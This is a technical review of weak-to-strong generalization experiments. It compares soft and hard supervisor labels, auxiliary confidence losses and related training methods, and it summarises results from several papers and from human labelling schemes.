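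Soft and hard labels both worked well overall. To find out when they differ, the researchers sorted the new images by the teacher's confidence and trained a separate student on each group. With high-confidence images, both kinds of label improved the student considerably. With low-confidence images, hard labels could make the student worse, but soft labels did not. Many of the low-confidence images showed things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A soft label can spread its probability over many classes for such an image, whereas thresholding assigns full probability to the top class even if the teacher gave it only 10%.

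With a larger teacher, however, hard labels did as well as soft ones or slightly better, and Xie and colleagues advise deciding case by case. The loss also included the correct labels, which would have limited the damage from wrong labels of either kind.

### Labels close to random guessing

The supervisor's labels may not need to be individually accurate if there are enough of them. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, constructed a case in which the supervisor's accuracy on a binary task approaches 50% while its student's approaches 100%. The student trains only on the supervisor's hard labels. It could represent the supervisor exactly, so its success is not simply due to being unable to copy the supervisor's errors.

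In their model, the correct class depends on a single direction in the data. The supervisor learns from too few correct labels, so it puts little weight on this direction and spreads the rest over many irrelevant ones. Its decisions are therefore right only slightly more often than chance. The student has more features, and the correct direction is one of the few along which they vary strongly.

The student fits all its labels, including the wrong ones, with the smallest weights it can. Small weights are enough in directions where the inputs vary a lot, so the student learns the weak but consistent signal there. The weight it needs to fit the wrong labels is spread so thinly over the other directions that it hardly affects predictions on new inputs, which is called benign overfitting.

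The result depends on several conditions:

- The student must have far more weak labels than the supervisor had correct ones. With too few, the student also guesses at random.
- The student's features must emphasise the correct direction more than the supervisor's do.
- The student must have more features than labels. With far more labels than features, a linear student would recover the supervisor's own weights and copy its decisions.
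- The inputs must follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, in which a few directions vary much more than the rest.

Wu and Sahai note that replacing the hard labels with the supervisor's real-valued scores would change only constants in their analysis. The student's success comes from its features and the number of labels, and thresholding neither causes nor prevents it.

### Errors that do not average out

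In all these results, the student corrects wrong labels only when correct labels on similar inputs, or a stronger pattern in its features, outweigh them. A supervisor's systematic errors may not be outweighed in this way. Suppose the six labels in the earlier example follow the second feature wherever it is not zero. The labels for (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are then both wrong. Least squares gives the weights 0.33 and 1, and the model predicts −0.67 and +0.67 for these two inputs, repeating both mistakes. Its thresholded predictions match the given labels, so refitting to them returns the same model, as does refitting to the soft predictions. Keeping only the decisions that match the given labels would not help either, because all six match.

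The share of wrong labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how many of them retraining will remove. It also didn't reliably predict how many a student learned when Burns and colleagues varied which labels were wrong. Das and colleagues proved their theorem only for errors that are equally likely on every input, and they leave other patterns of noise to future work. Wu and Sahai allow errors that the student could represent, but those errors are spread over many directions with little variation, unlike a preference for long answers.

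Weak supervisors in experiments usually learn from correct labels, so many of their mistakes come from what they failed to learn and are likely to follow patterns. Retraining could still remove their random errors, such as the noise in sampled labels. It could also correct a systematic mistake if the student's pretrained knowledge were strong enough for it to favor the right answer despite the wrong label in the first round of training. Thresholding would then turn a probability of 0.55 for the right answer into a full label for the second round. It would also give a full label to a wrong answer if the student had favored that answer at 0.55 despite a correct label.

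## Label and loss choices in weak-to-strong experiments

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues trained students on three kinds of task, and the form of the labels varied by task. On 22 language datasets, converted to yes-or-no questions, the student trained on the supervisor's probabilities. On chess puzzles, it trained on the single move the supervisor rated most likely, written out as text. The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The supervisor gave each reply a score, and the sigmoid of the difference served as a soft label. If the second reply scored 0.8 higher than the first, the label was 0.69.

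| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Soft | Hard | Soft |
| Student's output | Yes or no | A move | A score for each reply |
| Training | 2 epochs, early stopping on weak labels | 5 epochs, no early stopping | 1 epoch, no early stopping |
| PGR in plain fine-tuning | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models are close in size | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

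These results can't show which kind of label is better. Chess is the only task with hard labels, but it also differs from the other tasks in having many possible answers, longer training and no early stopping. The pretraining data matter too, because they included chess games by fairly strong players. Some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse at the puzzles than the same models before any fine-tuning. Hard labels could be responsible, since they train the student to be fully confident in wrong moves, but so could five epochs of training on bad moves in any format. The reward model results show that soft labels don't guarantee a good result either.

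The methods that helped most also differed by task. On chess, Burns and colleagues had each model in a chain label puzzles for a slightly larger one, which raised PGR for the largest students. The same method gave only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. Reward models improved by 10 to 20 points of PGR when the researchers first trained them to predict the text of the replies, without preference labels.

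### Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes

Larger students agreed less often with their supervisors on all three tasks, so the trend does not depend on soft labels. On the language tasks, it was especially strong on inputs the supervisor got wrong. It also appeared when Burns and colleagues measured cross-entropy instead of how often decisions matched, so the larger students moved away from the supervisor's probabilities as well as its choices.

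Students that agree less with their supervisors are not always more accurate. With the smallest chess supervisors, agreement fell as students grew but accuracy hardly changed, so the larger students must have replaced many of their supervisors' mistakes with different ones. When researchers added random noise to the weak labels in another test, students matched the original labels less well, particularly early in training, but did not become more accurate.

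The amount of copying also changes during training. When the gap between the models is large, the student's accuracy often rises at first and then falls before it has seen all the data once. To measure this drop, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to choose the best time to stop. On the language tasks, this gave a PGR about 15 points higher than at the end of training, and 10 points higher than stopping based on weak labels. Stopping based on weak labels therefore achieved only about a third of the gain from ideal stopping. In reward modelling, ideal stopping added about 5 points.

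A student that repeats mistakes may still represent the right answers internally. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the strong model's last-layer activations. It reached 72% accuracy on the original pretrained model and 78% on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning with correct labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had made the correct distinction easier to read from the activations, even though the student's own answers were less accurate than the classifier's.

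### A target that includes the student's own answer

To reduce copying, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. Let q be the weak label, p the student's probability for class 1, and ŷ the student's own thresholded prediction, which is 1 if p is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

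L = (1 − α) CE(q, p) + α CE(ŷ, p)

where α sets the weight of the student's own prediction. Because cross-entropy is linear in the label, this is the same as training on a single mixed label:

target = (1 − α) q + α ŷ

Suppose the student gives the true class a probability of 0.7 and the supervisor gives it 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 rounds the student's prediction up to 1. The table shows the target when the supervisor's label is left at 0.3 and when it is also thresholded.

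| Weak label for the true class | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| Hard, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Without the extra term, both labels would eventually reverse the student's answer. When the term has a weight of 0.5, the soft label lowers the student's probability for the correct answer from 0.7 to 0.65, so its answer stays correct, while the hard label lowers it to 0.5. At a weight of 0.75, both labels give targets above 0.7, so the student becomes more confident in the correct answer even though the label contradicts it.

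More generally, the target still favours the student's original answer if

α > (½ − q) / (1 − q)

where q is now the weak label for that answer. The minimum weight is 0.29 for a label of 0.3, 0.47 for a label of 0.05, and 0.5 for a hard label of 0. So soft labels make it easier for the student to keep its answer against a hesitant supervisor, but make almost no difference against a confident one.

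The weight also changes over time. Burns and colleagues raised α from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, which gives the student some time to learn the task from the weak labels. The maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. With a maximum of 0.5, α passes 0.29 after about 11% of training and reaches 0.5 only at 20%. A hard label therefore has almost twice as long as a soft label of 0.3 to reverse a correct answer. (This treats each input separately. In a real network, labels on similar inputs also affect the answer.)

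The loss also weakens the supervisor's correction when the student is wrong. If the supervisor gives the true class 0.7 and the student gives it 0.3, the target for that class is 0.35 when the student's hard prediction has a weight of 0.5, and 0.175 when the weight is 0.75. The method helps only if the student is usually right when the two models disagree, which is more likely when the student is much stronger.

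Burns and colleagues set the threshold t separately for each batch, rather than fixing it at one half, so that exactly half the examples counted as class 1. This prevents a student that leans towards one class from reinforcing that lean on every example. It can also push the student away from a correct prediction. If most predictions in the batch are above 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 counts as class 0, and the target in the example falls to 0.15 at a weight of 0.5. The balancing made little difference in most cases and a large one in a few. Balancing requires a known class balance and is only practical with a small number of classes, so it would not work for chess moves.

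With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students agreed with their supervisors less often, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes. In the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it had trained on. The researchers had tuned the method only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so they are less likely to have fitted it to the final test.

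But the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students. The largest students used a higher α, which may partly explain their better results. The loss also gave little or no benefit when supervisor and student were close in size, or on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. It recovered very little when the researchers made the supervisor's answers trivially easy to copy.

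### The same loss on public models

EleutherAI tested the confidence loss with Qwen1.5 0.5B as supervisor and Llama 3 8B as student, again using soft labels. All the models were almost perfect on four of the 25 datasets. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21. A one-sided t-test on the size of the differences gave p = 0.135, and a test based on their ranks gave p = 0.079, so neither result was significant at the usual 0.05 level.

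If the two losses were equally good, the confidence loss would win at least 16 of 21 comparisons only 1.3% of the time. The weaker t-test result suggests that most of the wins were small, or that some of the five defeats were large. EleutherAI also point out that Burns and colleagues saw little effect for models in this size range. EleutherAI's result is therefore compatible with a large benefit for much bigger students.

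They also tried a version that does not threshold the student's prediction, so that training penalises the entropy of the student's probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. When the student's probability is 0.55, the gradient raising the logit is 0.45 with thresholding and only 0.05 with the entropy penalty (before multiplying by α). At 0.97, the gradients are 0.03 and 0.10. Thresholding thus mainly strengthens hesitant predictions, while the entropy penalty has more effect on predictions that are already fairly confident.

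A third variant, the confidence-window loss, uses ordinary cross-entropy but skips every example on which the student is already confident, so a student at 0.97 would never train on a contradicting label. Neither alternative to plain cross-entropy was convincingly better. EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its own training data for a fresh copy of the same model, but two rounds brought no consistent improvement. Dropping the 10% of weak labels that conflicted most with a simple classifier on the student's activations didn't consistently help either. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already bring out most of what the student knows about these tasks.

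### Other ways to weigh the two models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced the fixed weight α with one that varies by image. They wanted the student to rely more on its own prediction when it is confident, and they measured confidence by how close the model's probabilities are to its hard label. Their published formula, however, works the other way. When the two models choose different classes, it simplifies to

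β = p_w / (p_s + p_w)

where β replaces α, p_s is the student's probability for its own choice and p_w is the student's probability for the supervisor's choice. A student at 0.7 in a binary task gets a weight of 0.3 on its own answer, and a student at 0.95 gets only 0.05. The more confident student is therefore pulled more strongly towards the weak label. This may be a misprint that does not affect the code behind their results.

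They tested the loss on CIFAR-100 with five pairs of image models, training each student only on its supervisor's predictions. The variable weight gave the highest accuracy for all five pairs, but it beat the fixed weight by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The fixed weight beat ordinary soft-label distillation for four of the five pairs, by up to 1.2 points. Students trained with ordinary distillation were already at least 3.8 points more accurate than their supervisors in all five pairs.

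Another option is a loss based on the product of the two models' probabilities. In the running example, the product for both classes is 0.7 × 0.3, so the target is 0.5 for each. If the weak label is hard, the product is zero for every class except the supervisor's choice, so the target is the same hard label. The student's confidence then has no effect, so this loss only makes sense with soft labels. In preliminary tests by Burns and colleagues, it did worse than the auxiliary confidence loss.

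In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) compared most of these losses on three of the language datasets. The student was always Qwen-14B, the supervisor was either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B, and the weak labels were soft. The table gives PGR in percent. The Jensen–Shannon loss measures how far the student's and supervisor's probabilities lie from their average. The selective method is Lang and colleagues' own.

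| Training | GPT-2: SciQ | GPT-2: BoolQ | GPT-2: CosmosQA | Qwen: SciQ | Qwen: BoolQ | Qwen: CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Auxiliary confidence | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Product | 58.9 | −15.6 | 27.6 | 58.3 | 32.3 | 36.1 |
| Variable weight | 32.4 | −8.3 | 2.7 | 60.4 | 26.1 | 9.4 |
| Reverse KL | 48.1 | 5.5 | 30.7 | 50.0 | 33.7 | 31.4 |
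| Jensen–Shannon | 53.3 | 3.6 | 21.2 | 52.1 | 40.1 | 25.6 |
| Selective | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

No single loss does best in every setting. On SciQ, the auxiliary confidence loss raises PGR by about 15 points with either supervisor. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as supervisor, it makes the student less accurate than its supervisor (62.2% compared with 64.9%). All three methods that reinforce the student's own predictions fail there, while the reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon losses do about as well as plain cross-entropy. GPT-2's labels on BoolQ may be too poor for the student to learn from them what the task is, in which case reinforcing its early answers would do harm.

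Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. With the Qwen supervisor on SciQ, the supervisor's accuracy is only 9.6 percentage points below the ceiling, so a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by about 10 points. If the test has about 1,000 questions, the usual size for SciQ, an accuracy of about 88% has a standard error of one point from random variation in the questions alone.

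The choice of loss also affects which labels researchers can use. The reverse KL doesn't work with hard labels, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance (which compares the square roots of the probabilities) do. In *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025), students trained with the Hellinger distance were the most robust when between 10% and 40% of the weak labels had added noise.

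### Letting the student replace some labels

The selective method is based on the idea that a student does not need weak labels for questions it can already answer. Lang and colleagues use ARC, a separate set of science questions with known answers, to train the student to predict the probability that it knows the answer to a question. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student's own answer replaces the weak label. The predictions were fairly good on tasks that resemble ARC, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 on SciQ, but failed on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where the area was 0.48.

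For the remaining questions, the method smooths the weak labels. Each new label is 90% the original weak label and 10% a weighted average of the labels of similar questions. For example, if a weak label is 0.3 and the weighted average for similar questions is 0.8, the new label is 0.35. Smoothing can therefore reverse the supervisor's decision only if the weak label gave the other class a probability above 0.44, which a hard label never does.

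Lang and colleagues tested the parts separately with the Qwen supervisor. On SciQ, smoothing alone changed the labels only slightly but reached a PGR of 63.1%, compared with 44.8% for plain fine-tuning and 70.8% for the full method. On CosmosQA, smoothing alone had no effect. Training the student to predict which questions it can answer, without replacing or smoothing any labels, reached 64.4% on SciQ and 29.7% on CosmosQA. Part of the full method's advantage may therefore come from the extra training on ARC. The other losses in the table were tested without ARC's correct answers, so the comparison is uneven.

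### Several supervisors, and labels for generated text

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, used five supervisors of about 1 billion parameters to teach students of about 7 billion. They first trained a separate student on each supervisor's labels. The tasks were SciQ and slot filling, in which a model reads a request to a home assistant and writes out details such as the time of a meeting. On SciQ, the auxiliary confidence loss raised PGR for every supervisor, from 0.52 to 0.63 on average. On slot filling, it lowered PGR for four of the five, and the average fell from 0.19 to 0.16. The loss again seems better suited to classification than to generating text.

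The researchers then combined all five supervisors with a Bayesian method. The student predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities, in order to represent how much supervisors might disagree. It does this by giving each class k a positive number aₖ. The main part of the loss on a label of class k is

log(Σⱼ aⱼ) − log aₖ

This loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for a model that gives class k the probability aₖ / Σⱼ aⱼ. The method differs from ordinary cross-entropy training by adding a penalty on evidence for classes other than the label. The supervisors' probabilities also weight the loss for each class, so their confidence still affects the loss.

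On SciQ, with the auxiliary confidence loss, the Bayesian method reached a PGR of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for averaging the five supervisors' losses. Without the auxiliary loss, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.63 and 0.64. The benefit therefore came from combining the Bayesian method with the student's own predictions.

Soft labels are harder to produce for generated text, because the supervisor and student may split words into different tokens. Cui and colleagues multiply the supervisor's token probabilities to get the probability of a whole word, then split it into probabilities for the student's tokens that multiply to the same value. Suppose the supervisor gives a word a probability of 0.64 and the student splits that word into two tokens. If the student's confidence is 0.9 at the first token and 0.5 at the second, the tokens receive probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.77, which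 multiply to roughly 0.64. The remaining probability at each position goes to other tokens in proportion to the student's own predictions.

An experiment on the slot-filling task tested how much these probabilities matter. The F1 score combines the share of the model's extracted details that are correct with the share of all correct details that it finds. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

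| Label for each token | F1 score | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Only the supervisor's written token | 0.656 | −0.15 ± 0.20 |
| With the probability of that token | 0.704 | 0.45 ± 0.31 |
| With probabilities for all tokens | 0.721 | 0.67 ± 0.17 |

With hard labels, the student did worse than its supervisors on average. Adding one probability per token improved the student's performance substantially, and the further gain from using a full distribution was no larger than the variation between runs.

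This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing soft against hard labels directly. The supervisors, student and task stay the same, but the full soft label depends on the student as well as the supervisor. The student's predictions determine how the label divides the remaining probability, much like an auxiliary loss, and the student's confidence affects how a word's probability is split. The results might also depend on the Bayesian loss, which penalises evidence against the label and could do more damage when a wrong label is hard. Cui and colleagues report only the score and PGR, so the test does not show how many of the supervisors' mistakes each student repeated.

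### The missing comparison

As of October 2026, no published weak-to-strong experiment seems to compare hard and soft labels with the same supervisor, student, data and loss. Researchers could easily add this comparison to most existing setups by thresholding the supervisor's probabilities, if they saved them. They have instead chosen one label format and varied the loss, the models or the pattern of errors. For example, the theory in *From Linear to Nonlinear* uses thresholded labels throughout, while Lang and colleagues and EleutherAI train on soft ones.

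Recent comparisons of label types come mostly from dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few artificial examples per class. In *X-AVDD* (2026), students trained on 20 examples per class, distilled from videos of musical instruments, reached 61.2% accuracy with hard labels alone and 74.1% with soft labels added. With 50 examples per class, the figures were 71.9% and 78.4%. *Pool-Select-Refine for Allocation-Aware Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) also found that soft labels matched or outperformed hard labels at every dataset size on artificial images.

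Soft labels have two advantages in this setting that they may lack in weak supervision. The student trains on very few examples, so extra information about each one helps a lot. The labels are also meant to preserve what a good model learned from the full dataset, so the student should copy them closely. Neither paper tests whether a strong student's prediction would differ from the label when the label is wrong.

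### Labels from people

The soft labels in these experiments come from models that report a probability for every answer, whereas human supervisors usually just choose one. If people would disagree about an input, the label from one randomly chosen person is a sampled label, because the chance of each answer equals the share of people who would give it. A majority vote is closer to a thresholded label. If 55% of people would call an animal in a photograph a cat, the chance that it is labeled a cat is 55% with one randomly chosen person, 57% with a majority vote of three, and about 84% with a majority vote of 101.

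Recording each class's share of the votes, instead of only the majority choice, gives a soft label. The CIFAR-10H dataset does this with about 50 people's labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. If 40 of 50 people choose "cat", the soft label for that class is 0.80, with a standard error of about 0.06. Collecting this many answers is expensive, and for difficult work there may not be 50 people qualified to judge.

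Asking each person for a confidence score is a cheaper way to get soft labels. Sugiyama and Uchida note that an expert can add a confidence score to a hard label even when collecting the label again is impossible. People may not need to rate every class. *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals* (2022) reduced human soft labels for images to express uncertainty over only two of the ten classes. Keeping three or four classes added little benefit on test images similar to the training data, but seemed to help on less similar ones.

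According to *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), different people may give the same example different confidence values because of personal biases, and skewed values can make a classifier worse. The review describes an alternative in which people look at two examples and estimate the difference between their probabilities of belonging to a class. Someone who overstates both probabilities by 0.1 still gives the correct difference.

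A third way is to train a model on people's hard labels and use its probabilities. Burns and colleagues did this with reward models, which they trained on human choices between replies and then used to produce soft labels for the student. The probabilities depend on both the people's judgment and the model's calibration.

Vote shares and stated confidence describe different kinds of uncertainty. Fifty people who are each only 60% sure may all choose the same answer, which gives a vote share of 100%. If one person confidently holds a minority view, only the vote share shows the disagreement. When everyone is confident in the same mistake, both kinds of soft label are as wrong as the hard label.
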